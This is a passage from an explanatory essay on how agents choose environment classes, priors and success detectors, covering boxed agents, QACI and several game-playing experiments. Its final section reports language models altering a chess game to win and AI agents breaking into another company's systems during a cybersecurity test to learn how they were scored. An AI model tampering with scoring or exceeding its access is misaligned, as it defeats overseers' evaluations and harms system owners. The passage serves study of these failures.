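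Designers choose the prior, so the third assumption looks like the easiest to change. But a prior that favours "winning earns the reward" has to identify winning inside each hypothesis, which is an unsolved problem. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss other approaches, such as agents that count only near-term reward or that imitate people, and raise concerns about each.

### Narrow and wide environment classes

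Whether a player would consider changing the scoreboard depends on its environment class. A narrow class for chess contains only functions from positions to replies. None of these hypotheses includes a scoreboard, so the player can only evaluate plans for choosing moves. A wide class contains whole worlds, each with a board, an opponent, a scoreboard and a camera.

Suppose an honest game gives a 60% chance of winning and an attempt to change the scoreboard works 95% of the time.

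| Environment class | What the detector reads | Play honestly | Change the scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and replies | The moves | 0.60 | Not an available plan |
| Worlds with a scoreboard | The scoreboard | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Worlds with a scoreboard | The game itself | 0.60 | 0 |

The player in the first row can't represent the other plan, however well it searches, so it isn't more honest than the player in the second. Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, has drawn attention to AI systems that solve problems in a domain they are given. Such a system can be extremely good at this without having a goal about anything outside the domain.

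A narrow class of environments works for a game like chess because the designer can write down the rules completely. It doesn't work for a goal like fetching coffee, where the player has to reason about the physical world. The player's possible moves also have to be limited. If the player can type arbitrary commands and learns by trial and error, it may stumble on one that changes the result without having any model of why it works. AI models have altered a game or test instead of winning or passing it.

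With a wide class, the hypotheses may also describe the player. *Embedded Agency* points out that Emmy is made of the same pieces as the rest of her world, so she also has to worry about threats from inside herself, such as a part of her reasoning that starts pursuing a different goal. Her success detector is also made of the same pieces as the rest of her world.

Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* describes an agent that can consider a wide class of environments but has little reason to make use of that breadth. The agent shares a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent cares only about reward within the current episode. A cancer researcher could go in, ask for a research proposal, leave to test it and come back with the results. The agent gains nothing from affecting the world outside, because any effect would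 come after the episode's last reward.

The agent might still wrongly believe that outside events influence its reward during the episode. Cohen's design therefore penalises hypotheses that need a lot of memory, assuming that modelling the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room. Cohen has proved that the agent will not try to gain outside power in the long run, and suspects that it never would. The proof depends on the memory assumption, on other assumptions, and on the room being properly sealed. The agent can still try to mislead the operator inside the room, because a proposal that only looks good may earn as much reward as one that works.

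### Scoring the environment instead of the observations

Other proposals keep the wide class but change the detector's input. In the simplest, Heinisch develops a utility function on histories. Alex Mennen, Bill Hibbard, and Tamsin Leake with Julia Persson have each proposed looking further into the environment. All four proposals require the designer to locate something.

| Proposal | What receives the score | What the designer has to locate |
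|---|---|---|
| Heinisch | The history | A win in the player's stream of observations |
| Mennen | Each environment program, with the player's actions | A win inside every program in the class |
| Hibbard | The internal state of a learned model | A win among the model's variables |
| Leake and Persson | The world, by a standard that a simulated person works out | A known block of data inside every program, and the reply to it |

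Heinisch's version includes rewards as a special case, since the utility function can add them up. Heinisch considers it safer than a reward for this reason, but harder to build, because the designer has to describe in advance the patterns that people value. It still scores only what the player does and sees.

Mennen's proposal, from 2012, relies on the fact that a program for the environment, together with the player's actions, determines everything that happens, including events the player never sees. The player chooses its actions to maximise

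Σ 1/2^ℓ(q) × U(q, a₁…aₘ)

where the sum covers every program q that fits the history so far and U scores what happens inside q. If the player covers the camera and then loses, U can give 0 whatever the camera shows. The player can also care about a success it will never observe, like the person firing flares from a lifeboat.

A detector on histories can produce any behaviour that this allows. Averaging U over the programs that fit a complete history, using their posterior weights, gives a detector D on histories that leads to the same choices. But hardly any designer could write this D directly, because it takes account of what a covered camera probably hides.

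But U has to recognise a win in every program, and programs can represent the same game in different ways. One might store the position as 64 squares, another might track only particles, and a third might store only the values of fields at points in space. All three could predict the same camera images. A definition of checkmate written for squares doesn't apply to the second program, and one written for particles doesn't apply to the third. The player may also start with one description and later find another that fits the evidence better. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011, and suggested translating the old goal by matching states of the two models that behave alike.

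Some programs may contain no game. Suppose the program "board" simulates a game and a camera, while "images" generates the camera's pictures directly. If U counts a picture of a win as success in "images", then, using the numbers from the scoreboard example, covering the camera is worth 0.95 in "images" and 0 in "board". Honest play is worth 0.6 in both. The player covers the camera if the weight of "images" is above 0.6/0.95, or about 63%. Evidence may never change this weight, because both programs predict the same pictures. If U is always 0 in "images", that program no longer affects the choice, but the designer then has to distinguish the two kinds of program.

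The class may also contain no program that matches the real world, for example because the world is too complex. In that case, the programs that predict observations well get the most weight. They needn't be good at representing the things U is supposed to score, because the updating depends only on their predictions.

Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment and then applies a utility function to the model's internal variables. This is easier than scoring every program, because someone could inspect a single model and work out which variables represent the chess pieces. However, the variables aren't labelled, and the designer has to identify them again if the agent replaces the model. The agent also relies on the most probable model and ignores the others, which was a mistake in the coin game.

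In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but replies that an inaccurate one also causes much simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot while drying their hair. This is a fair answer to the complaint that accuracy is hard to achieve. It doesn't solve the problem of labels, because even a perfectly accurate model made of particles doesn't indicate which particles make up a chess piece.

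### Locating data instead of concepts

With QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), Leake and Persson try to avoid defining any concept. They published a formal version in 2023. Somebody stores a large, unique block of data on a computer as the question. A researcher then works for a fixed time, perhaps a week, and stores another block as the answer.

The formal goal is defined by a calculation over every program that might describe the universe. In each program, the calculation finds the question block, replaces it with a different question, runs the program forward and reads off the answer the researcher would have given. The new question might be what the AI should value. If a week isn't long enough, the researcher can answer with another question, which starts another simulated week. The final answer is the standard for scoring the world.

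The designers know every bit of the question block, whereas nobody knows how to define coffee in terms of particles. But they still need a rule for what counts as finding the block, because a program might store it in any format. The rule can't allow every decoder. Flipping the right bits turns any million-bit string into any other, so a decoder that contains a list of a million flips could "find" the question anywhere. Requiring short decoders removes most of these false matches. There are fewer than 2^1001 decoders of at most 1,000 bits, so the chance that any of them turns a particular random string into the block is less than 2^1001/2^1,000,000.

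A true match can also be the wrong copy of the block. The computer may have made backup copies, and replacing one of those wouldn't change what the researcher reads. A universe may contain many copies of the researcher, or somebody may have planted a copy of the block to supply their own answer, much like the inhabitants in Christiano's argument about the universal prior. The decoder also has to work in reverse, so that writing a new question changes the block and leaves the researcher and the room unchanged.

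If all these rules worked, the standard for scoring the world would be a mathematical fact, like the factors of 8,051. Computing it exactly would require simulating whole universes, which nobody could do, so an AI would have to estimate it from indirect evidence. Any mistakes the researcher made would carry over into the standard. There is no proof that the rules pick out the right block in a realistic universe, and no one can check by running the definition.

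## Experiments with programs that face unknown opponents

Nobody can run AIXI or the full QACI calculation, but an ordinary computer can run the construction, or something close to it, with a much smaller environment class. The designer has to choose the class, the prior, the success detector and a planner, which finds a good action without working through every possible future.

### An approximation of AIXI on small games

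*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first practical program built directly on AIXI. The program encodes every action, observation and reward as bits. Its environment class consists of rules that predict the next bit from the most recent bits, up to a fixed number D. Each rule is a tree that branches whenever it checks another bit.

The prior favours small trees, much as AIXI's favours short programs, and each extra node roughly halves a tree's weight. A rule that ignores the past has one node and weight 1/2. A rule that checks only the last bit has three nodes and weight 1/8. Considering the trees one at a time would take on the order of 2^(2^D) steps, but context tree weighting, a method from data compression, updates the whole mixture in about D steps per bit.

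The detector adds up rewards, as AIXI's does. The planner samples possible futures from the mixture and gives more of its samples to actions that have done well so far. The program starts without the rules of any game. After training, Veness and colleagues switched off its random exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 moves.

| Game | Opponent | Average reward per move | Best possible | Training moves |
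|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Moves at random | 0.60 | Below 0.67 | 500,000 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Repeats rock after winning with it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | Plays an equilibrium strategy | 0.06 | 0.056 | 5 million |

The rock-paper-scissors opponent throws at random unless it has just won with rock, in which case it throws rock again. Every throw breaks even on average against random throws, so a player who looks only one round ahead has no reason to prefer any of them. But losing to rock with scissors makes the opponent's next throw predictable, so the best plan is to throw scissors until it loses to rock and then throw paper. A third of the scissors throws meet rock, so one round in four is a certain win and the average score is 0.25 per round. With a simpler planner that chose each move as if all later moves would be random, the program scored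 0.20.

In noughts and crosses, a win scored 2, a draw 1, a loss −2 and an illegal move −3. A win takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 2/3 per move. Hutter had doubted that AIXI could learn this game in a realistic time without extra feedback. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on a slightly simpler version of the program, reports that the main difficulty was learning to avoid illegal moves. The program did learn the game, but the 500,000 moves amount to at least 100,000 games, and the separate penalty for illegal moves gave it more feedback than wins and losses alone would have.

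Kuhn poker uses a three-card deck. The opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, which cannot be exploited, so the second player can average at most 1/18 of a chip per hand against it. The program's average of 0.06 is consistent with perfect play. However, every hand wins or loses at least one chip, so luck alone would typically shift an average over 5,000 hands by 0.014 or more, which is too much to distinguish perfect play from slightly imperfect play.

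In theory, a player who maximises expected success needs no separate rule for exploring. This program could not plan far enough ahead to explore without one, so Veness and colleagues had it move at random during training, with a probability that fell slowly. In noughts and crosses the probability was still about 61% after 500,000 moves. The results therefore measure how well the program predicts and plans with what it has learned, but not whether maximising expected success leads to the right amount of exploration.

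The same tests include a puzzle in which the player has to gather information. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. Opening a door after a single answer would lose 6.5 points on average. A player who listens until one door has two more answers in its favor than the other is 97% sure where the gold is, and averages about 1.08 points per step. The program averaged 1.12, which it could not have done without listening more than once.

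It also made progress on a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

In the three table games, the opponents followed fixed rules that trees in the class could represent, and none of them tried to predict the program. So these games provide no evidence about a player whose class leaves out the true environment, or about opponents who model the player in return. Veness and colleagues expected their program to fail on real images or sound, because a tree that predicted them well would be too large to learn. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) later extended the program so that the rules can check logical statements about the history instead of only recent bits, which makes it easier to build in background knowledge.

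### A prior over poker strategies

In most forms of poker, a player often doesn't find out which cards the opponent held. Suppose an opponent has a king, a queen or a jack with equal probability. An honest player bets only with the king, while a bluffer bets with anything, and White, the player from the chess example, thinks each type equally likely. If the opponent bets and White folds, White saves chips but doesn't see the card. The probability of a bluffer then rises to 3/4, because a bluffer is three times as likely to bet as an honest player. If White pays to see the card instead, the probability rises to 1 if it is a jack and returns to 1/2 if it is the king.

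*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2005) applies this reasoning to whole strategies. The main test game was Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. The environment class contains strategies that fix the probabilities of folding, calling and raising in every situation. The prior treats each situation separately and is centred on equal probabilities for the three actions. Before each match of 200 hands, the program drew 1,000 strategies from this prior, then updated their weights after every hand. The detector counts chips. The paper compares three planning methods: the best response to the whole posterior, the best response to the most probable strategy, and Thompson sampling.

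Against opponents drawn from the same prior, all three methods won more than a program that relied on observed frequencies without a prior. Two of the methods reached a steady rate of winning within ten hands. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most favourable test a Bayesian player could have.

The next opponent played an exact equilibrium strategy, which no player can beat on average. In fewer than 20 hands, one of the 1,000 sampled strategies dominated the posterior, although the equilibrium strategy was almost certainly not among them. Bayes' rule produced the same false confidence as in the earlier fair coin example. The three methods then played almost identically, since all were responding to the same strategy. With a larger sample, the posterior would have taken longer to concentrate on one strategy.

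After some bad luck, the program without a prior could conclude that its opponent always had a winning hand. It then folded, so it never saw the cards that would have corrected this mistake. White's endless draws under the dogmatic prior have the same cause, but here a few unlucky hands were enough to start the folding.

Full Texas hold'em has about 10^18 states even with fixed bet sizes, so a player almost never meets the same situation twice. Southey and colleagues therefore used a prior in which ten numbers, such as how often a player bluffs, determine a whole strategy. An expert chose the likely range of each number. Over 200 hands the Bayesian program did about as well as the frequency-based one, with a small advantage towards the end. A good prior for a large game has to link different situations, so that a bluff in one hand changes the player's predictions for other hands.

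### When the prior matters after the player knows the opponent

In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) tested whether a player who soon identifies the opponent still needs a good prior. They used 78 games in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4, and these ranks serve as payoffs.

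The environment class held ten types of opponent, nine generated at random and one that was always correct. The types included decision trees, small neural networks, and players who punished any departure from an agreed pattern. The detector added up the player's payoffs, and the planner worked out every possible future for a fixed number of rounds. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting the prior. One gave every type the same weight, and another, the "utility prior", favoured types against which the player could do well.

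The utility prior weights each type by an estimate of how much the player could earn from it over five rounds, raised to the tenth power. If one type would yield 15 and another 12, the first gets (15/12)^10, or about 9.3, times the weight of the second. With only these two types, the first would get 90% of the total weight.

The program often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and usually within 20. But the choice of prior affected long-run payoffs, and many of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Albrecht and colleagues found such effects with every kind of type, opponent and game they tried, including matches of 10,000 rounds against opponents who were learning about the player.

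They attribute this to the first few moves. Different priors lead to different openings, and the opponent responds to the opening. Suppose an opponent cooperates until the player first defects, then punishes forever. A player that opens with a defection because its prior suggested the opponent wouldn't retaliate will soon identify the opponent correctly, but only after triggering a punishment it can't undo.

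Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect of the prior, because the player could see how to repair a bad start. In other cases it increased the effect. Two types of opponent may behave alike for two rounds and differently after that, so a player who looks only two rounds ahead opens the same way whichever type it expects.

The utility prior consistently gave the player higher payoffs than equal weights, probably because the player's planning horizon was short. If the opponent is equally likely to be any of the ten types, equal weights are the correct beliefs, and no other prior could do better on average for a player who planned to the end of the game. An optimistic prior makes a player with a short horizon try openings whose rewards come after that horizon, much as the optimistic exploration methods do. A prior tuned in this way can be useful, but it no longer describes what the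 player should believe about the opponent.

### When every type is wrong

In these experiments the true type was always on the list. Albrecht and colleagues address the case where it is missing with examples and theorems instead of experiments. In one example, the opponent alternates left, right, left, right, and the player must match the opponent's action once. The player considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong, and each correctly predicts only about half the opponent's moves. But both correctly predict "right" for the second round, so the player succeeds by then.

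If the player's only hypothesis is instead that the opponent plays right, left, right, left, it chooses the wrong side in every round and never completes the task, though it expects each move to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a general learning method to the list of opponent types, so that some hypothesis eventually fits the opponent. This works against a fixed pattern, but not against an opponent who can compute the player's move and always does the opposite.

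They also prove that hypothesised types can be wrong about the opponent and still be good enough, as long as the errors don't affect the task. If play based on the hypothesised types moves between equivalent situations with the same probabilities as play based on the true types, the player is just as likely to finish the task within any given time.

Since a posterior can't show that the whole list is wrong, Albrecht and colleagues add a statistical test that the player can run during the game. The program generates moves from a hypothesis and checks whether the opponent's real moves are unusual by comparison. In the earlier coin example, a player who had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses was almost certain that the coin landed heads 20% of the time. Under that hypothesis, 100 tosses should give about 20 heads, give or take 4, so a test of this kind would reject it. Rejecting a hypothesis doesn't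 supply a better one, but the player can then switch to a cautious policy such as minimax.

### A robot that infers its adversary's rules

*Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* (Fu, Tanner and colleagues, 2012) uses no probabilities. Its robot has to visit all four rooms of a small apartment while an adversary controls the six doors between them. Two doors are closed at any time. On each turn the adversary may open one of them and close another, but only certain pairs of closed doors are allowed, and the robot doesn't know which.

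The environment class consists of rules in which the possible next pairs depend only on the current pair. Instead of using a prior, the robot starts by assuming that the doors never change, and adds each new move it sees to a list of moves the adversary can make. The detector checks whether the robot has visited all four rooms. The planner works backward from success to find positions from which the robot can win whichever listed moves the adversary makes, and it assumes that the adversary has no other moves.

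| Robot | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't learn | 300 | 0 |
| Infers the adversary's rules | 300 | 79 (26%) |
| Knows the rules from the start | 300 | 82 (27%) |

The learning robot had a complete model of the adversary after 125 turns, or about 42 games. A perfect player can force a win from only 6 of the 24 starting positions, so 75 wins in 300 games would be typical, which is why the robot's win rate looks low. Chance differences in starting positions could easily account for the three-win gap between the last two robots.

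In one winning position, the robot starts in room 1, and the adversary's best defence only delays it. The robot goes to room 4, then room 2, back through room 1 and finally to room 3, and the adversary cannot legally block the route at any step. The non-learning robot plans as if the doors were fixed and gets trapped.

Here, learning the environment made the difference between never winning and winning almost as often as possible. The case was easy because the adversary's rules were in the class and deterministic, and losing a game had no consequences beyond that game. Fu and colleagues also considered two more permissive sets of rules for the doors. Under either set, even a robot that knows everything about the adversary can't force a win from any starting position.

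### Networks that learn to update

The programs so far store their hypotheses explicitly. A neural network can learn to behave in nearly the same way, without a list of environments or a formula for Bayes' rule, if it trains on many environments drawn at random and keeps a memory within each one.

The coin game from the beginning shows why this works. Two coins are tossed in each round, and they are either both fair or both biased to land heads 80% of the time. Suppose a designer generates 10,000 training games, 7,500 with fair coins and 2,500 with biased ones. The network receives the results of the tosses as input, but not the type of coin, and has to output a probability that both coins land heads in the next round.

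About 1,875 games with fair coins and 1,600 with biased coins open with two heads. In the second round, two heads come up again in about 469 of the first group and 1,024 of the second, which is 1,493 of 3,475 games, or 43%. The standard training penalty is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency, so training pushes the network towards 0.43 for this history. The mixture environment gives the same probability because the calculation is the same.

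The designer still sets a prior by choosing the proportions in which to mix the training games, and the posterior is implicit in the network's memory of the current game. The same argument applies to actions. If the training score is the average success over randomly drawn opponents, the policy with the best possible score maximises expected success under that distribution.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind tested how closely real networks follow this theory, using prediction tasks and slot machines simple enough for an exact Bayesian solution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian player, and their internal states tracked much the same information. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the idea by training networks on the output of randomly generated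 programs, so that the training data approximated Solomonoff's universal prior.

The theory describes a perfectly trained network. Real training gives little practice on rare histories, so the network may handle them badly. If an opponent is unlike anything in training, Bayes' rule would still give a definite prediction, though possibly a bad one. The theory doesn't determine what the network will do in that case, because that depends on how the network generalises.

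Language models learn from text instead of a designed set of games, so nobody has chosen their prior over opponents. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models could work out a user's preferences from the flights the user chose over several rounds. The models improved much less from round to round than a Bayesian program did. After further training on that program's answers, they did much better, including on tasks outside the training data. Models of that time could therefore learn the Bayesian method, although ordinary training had not reliably taught it to them.

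Other programs combine learned networks with explicit beliefs. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies games whose players have partly shared interests. One is a stag hunt, where hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The environment class is a set of goals that the other players may have, and a network learns how a player with each goal behaves. The detector is the program's own reward. The planner searches ahead several times, using goals drawn from the program's current beliefs about the other players.

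During a game, the program updates its beliefs about the other players' goals by Bayes' rule, using the network's estimate of how likely each move is under each goal. Between games, it shifts its starting beliefs towards the goals it has recently inferred, so it can follow a player whose goals change. Huang and colleagues report that, within a few games, it adapted to unfamiliar players better than the other learning programs they tried.

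### Strong play without a model of the opponent

The best-known programs for competitive games mostly don't model the individual opponent. In 2015, Michael Bowling, who helped design the Bayesian poker player, and colleagues published a strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, the larger of the two games in *Bayes' Bluff*. The strategy is so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play would not be enough to beat it with statistical confidence. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 without adapting to their habits. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues trained a program against itself and had it search during play, reaching superhuman strength at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

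These programs win because people make mistakes against sound play, but they may still win less than they could, like the random thrower in the rock-paper-scissors tournament. Nashed and Zilberstein mention an experiment in which people playing rock-paper-scissors against each other fell into patterns that their opponents failed to exploit. They also point out that a chess engine has to ignore some lines of play to save time, so an opponent who knew which lines it ignored could set traps in them.

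Computer games have therefore given only limited support to the full construction. When a designer can find a near-perfect strategy, the program can beat almost everyone without a prior over opponents. The prior matters more when the aim is to win by as much as possible, when the opponent shares some of the player's interests, or when sound play only draws, as in White's chess position.

### Programs that change the game instead of winning it

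All these experiments kept the success detector out of the player's reach. A poker program could bet or fold, but it couldn't edit its chip count. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI systems, removed this protection in a 2025 study, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. The researchers gave language models general access to the computer running a chess game and told them to win against a very strong chess engine, which they had almost no chance of beating through honest play.

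Some models altered the game instead of playing it. OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in 37% of its games and won that way in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried it in 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so these percentages apply only to those models under those instructions.

The study supports the earlier point about wide environment classes, since these models could act on the computer as well as on the board. Nobody told the models to use only legal moves, so it is fair to say they followed the literal request. The problem is that the request allowed a different success detector from the one the designers intended.

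The rates don't fit an ideal player with either detector. Altering the game produced a recorded win in about one attempt in six, and honest play almost never did. An ideal player who knew this would have tried to alter the game every time if success meant any recorded win, and never if it meant a win by legal moves. The models may have been unsure what the researchers wanted, may have failed to think of altering the game, or may not have been maximising anything consistently. Given McGregor and colleagues' theorem, the rates alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

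OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and in August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. An ideal player that already has its success detector would gain nothing from this knowledge, but a player unsure how its success will be judged could gain a great deal, whether it meant to do the task well or only to get the score.
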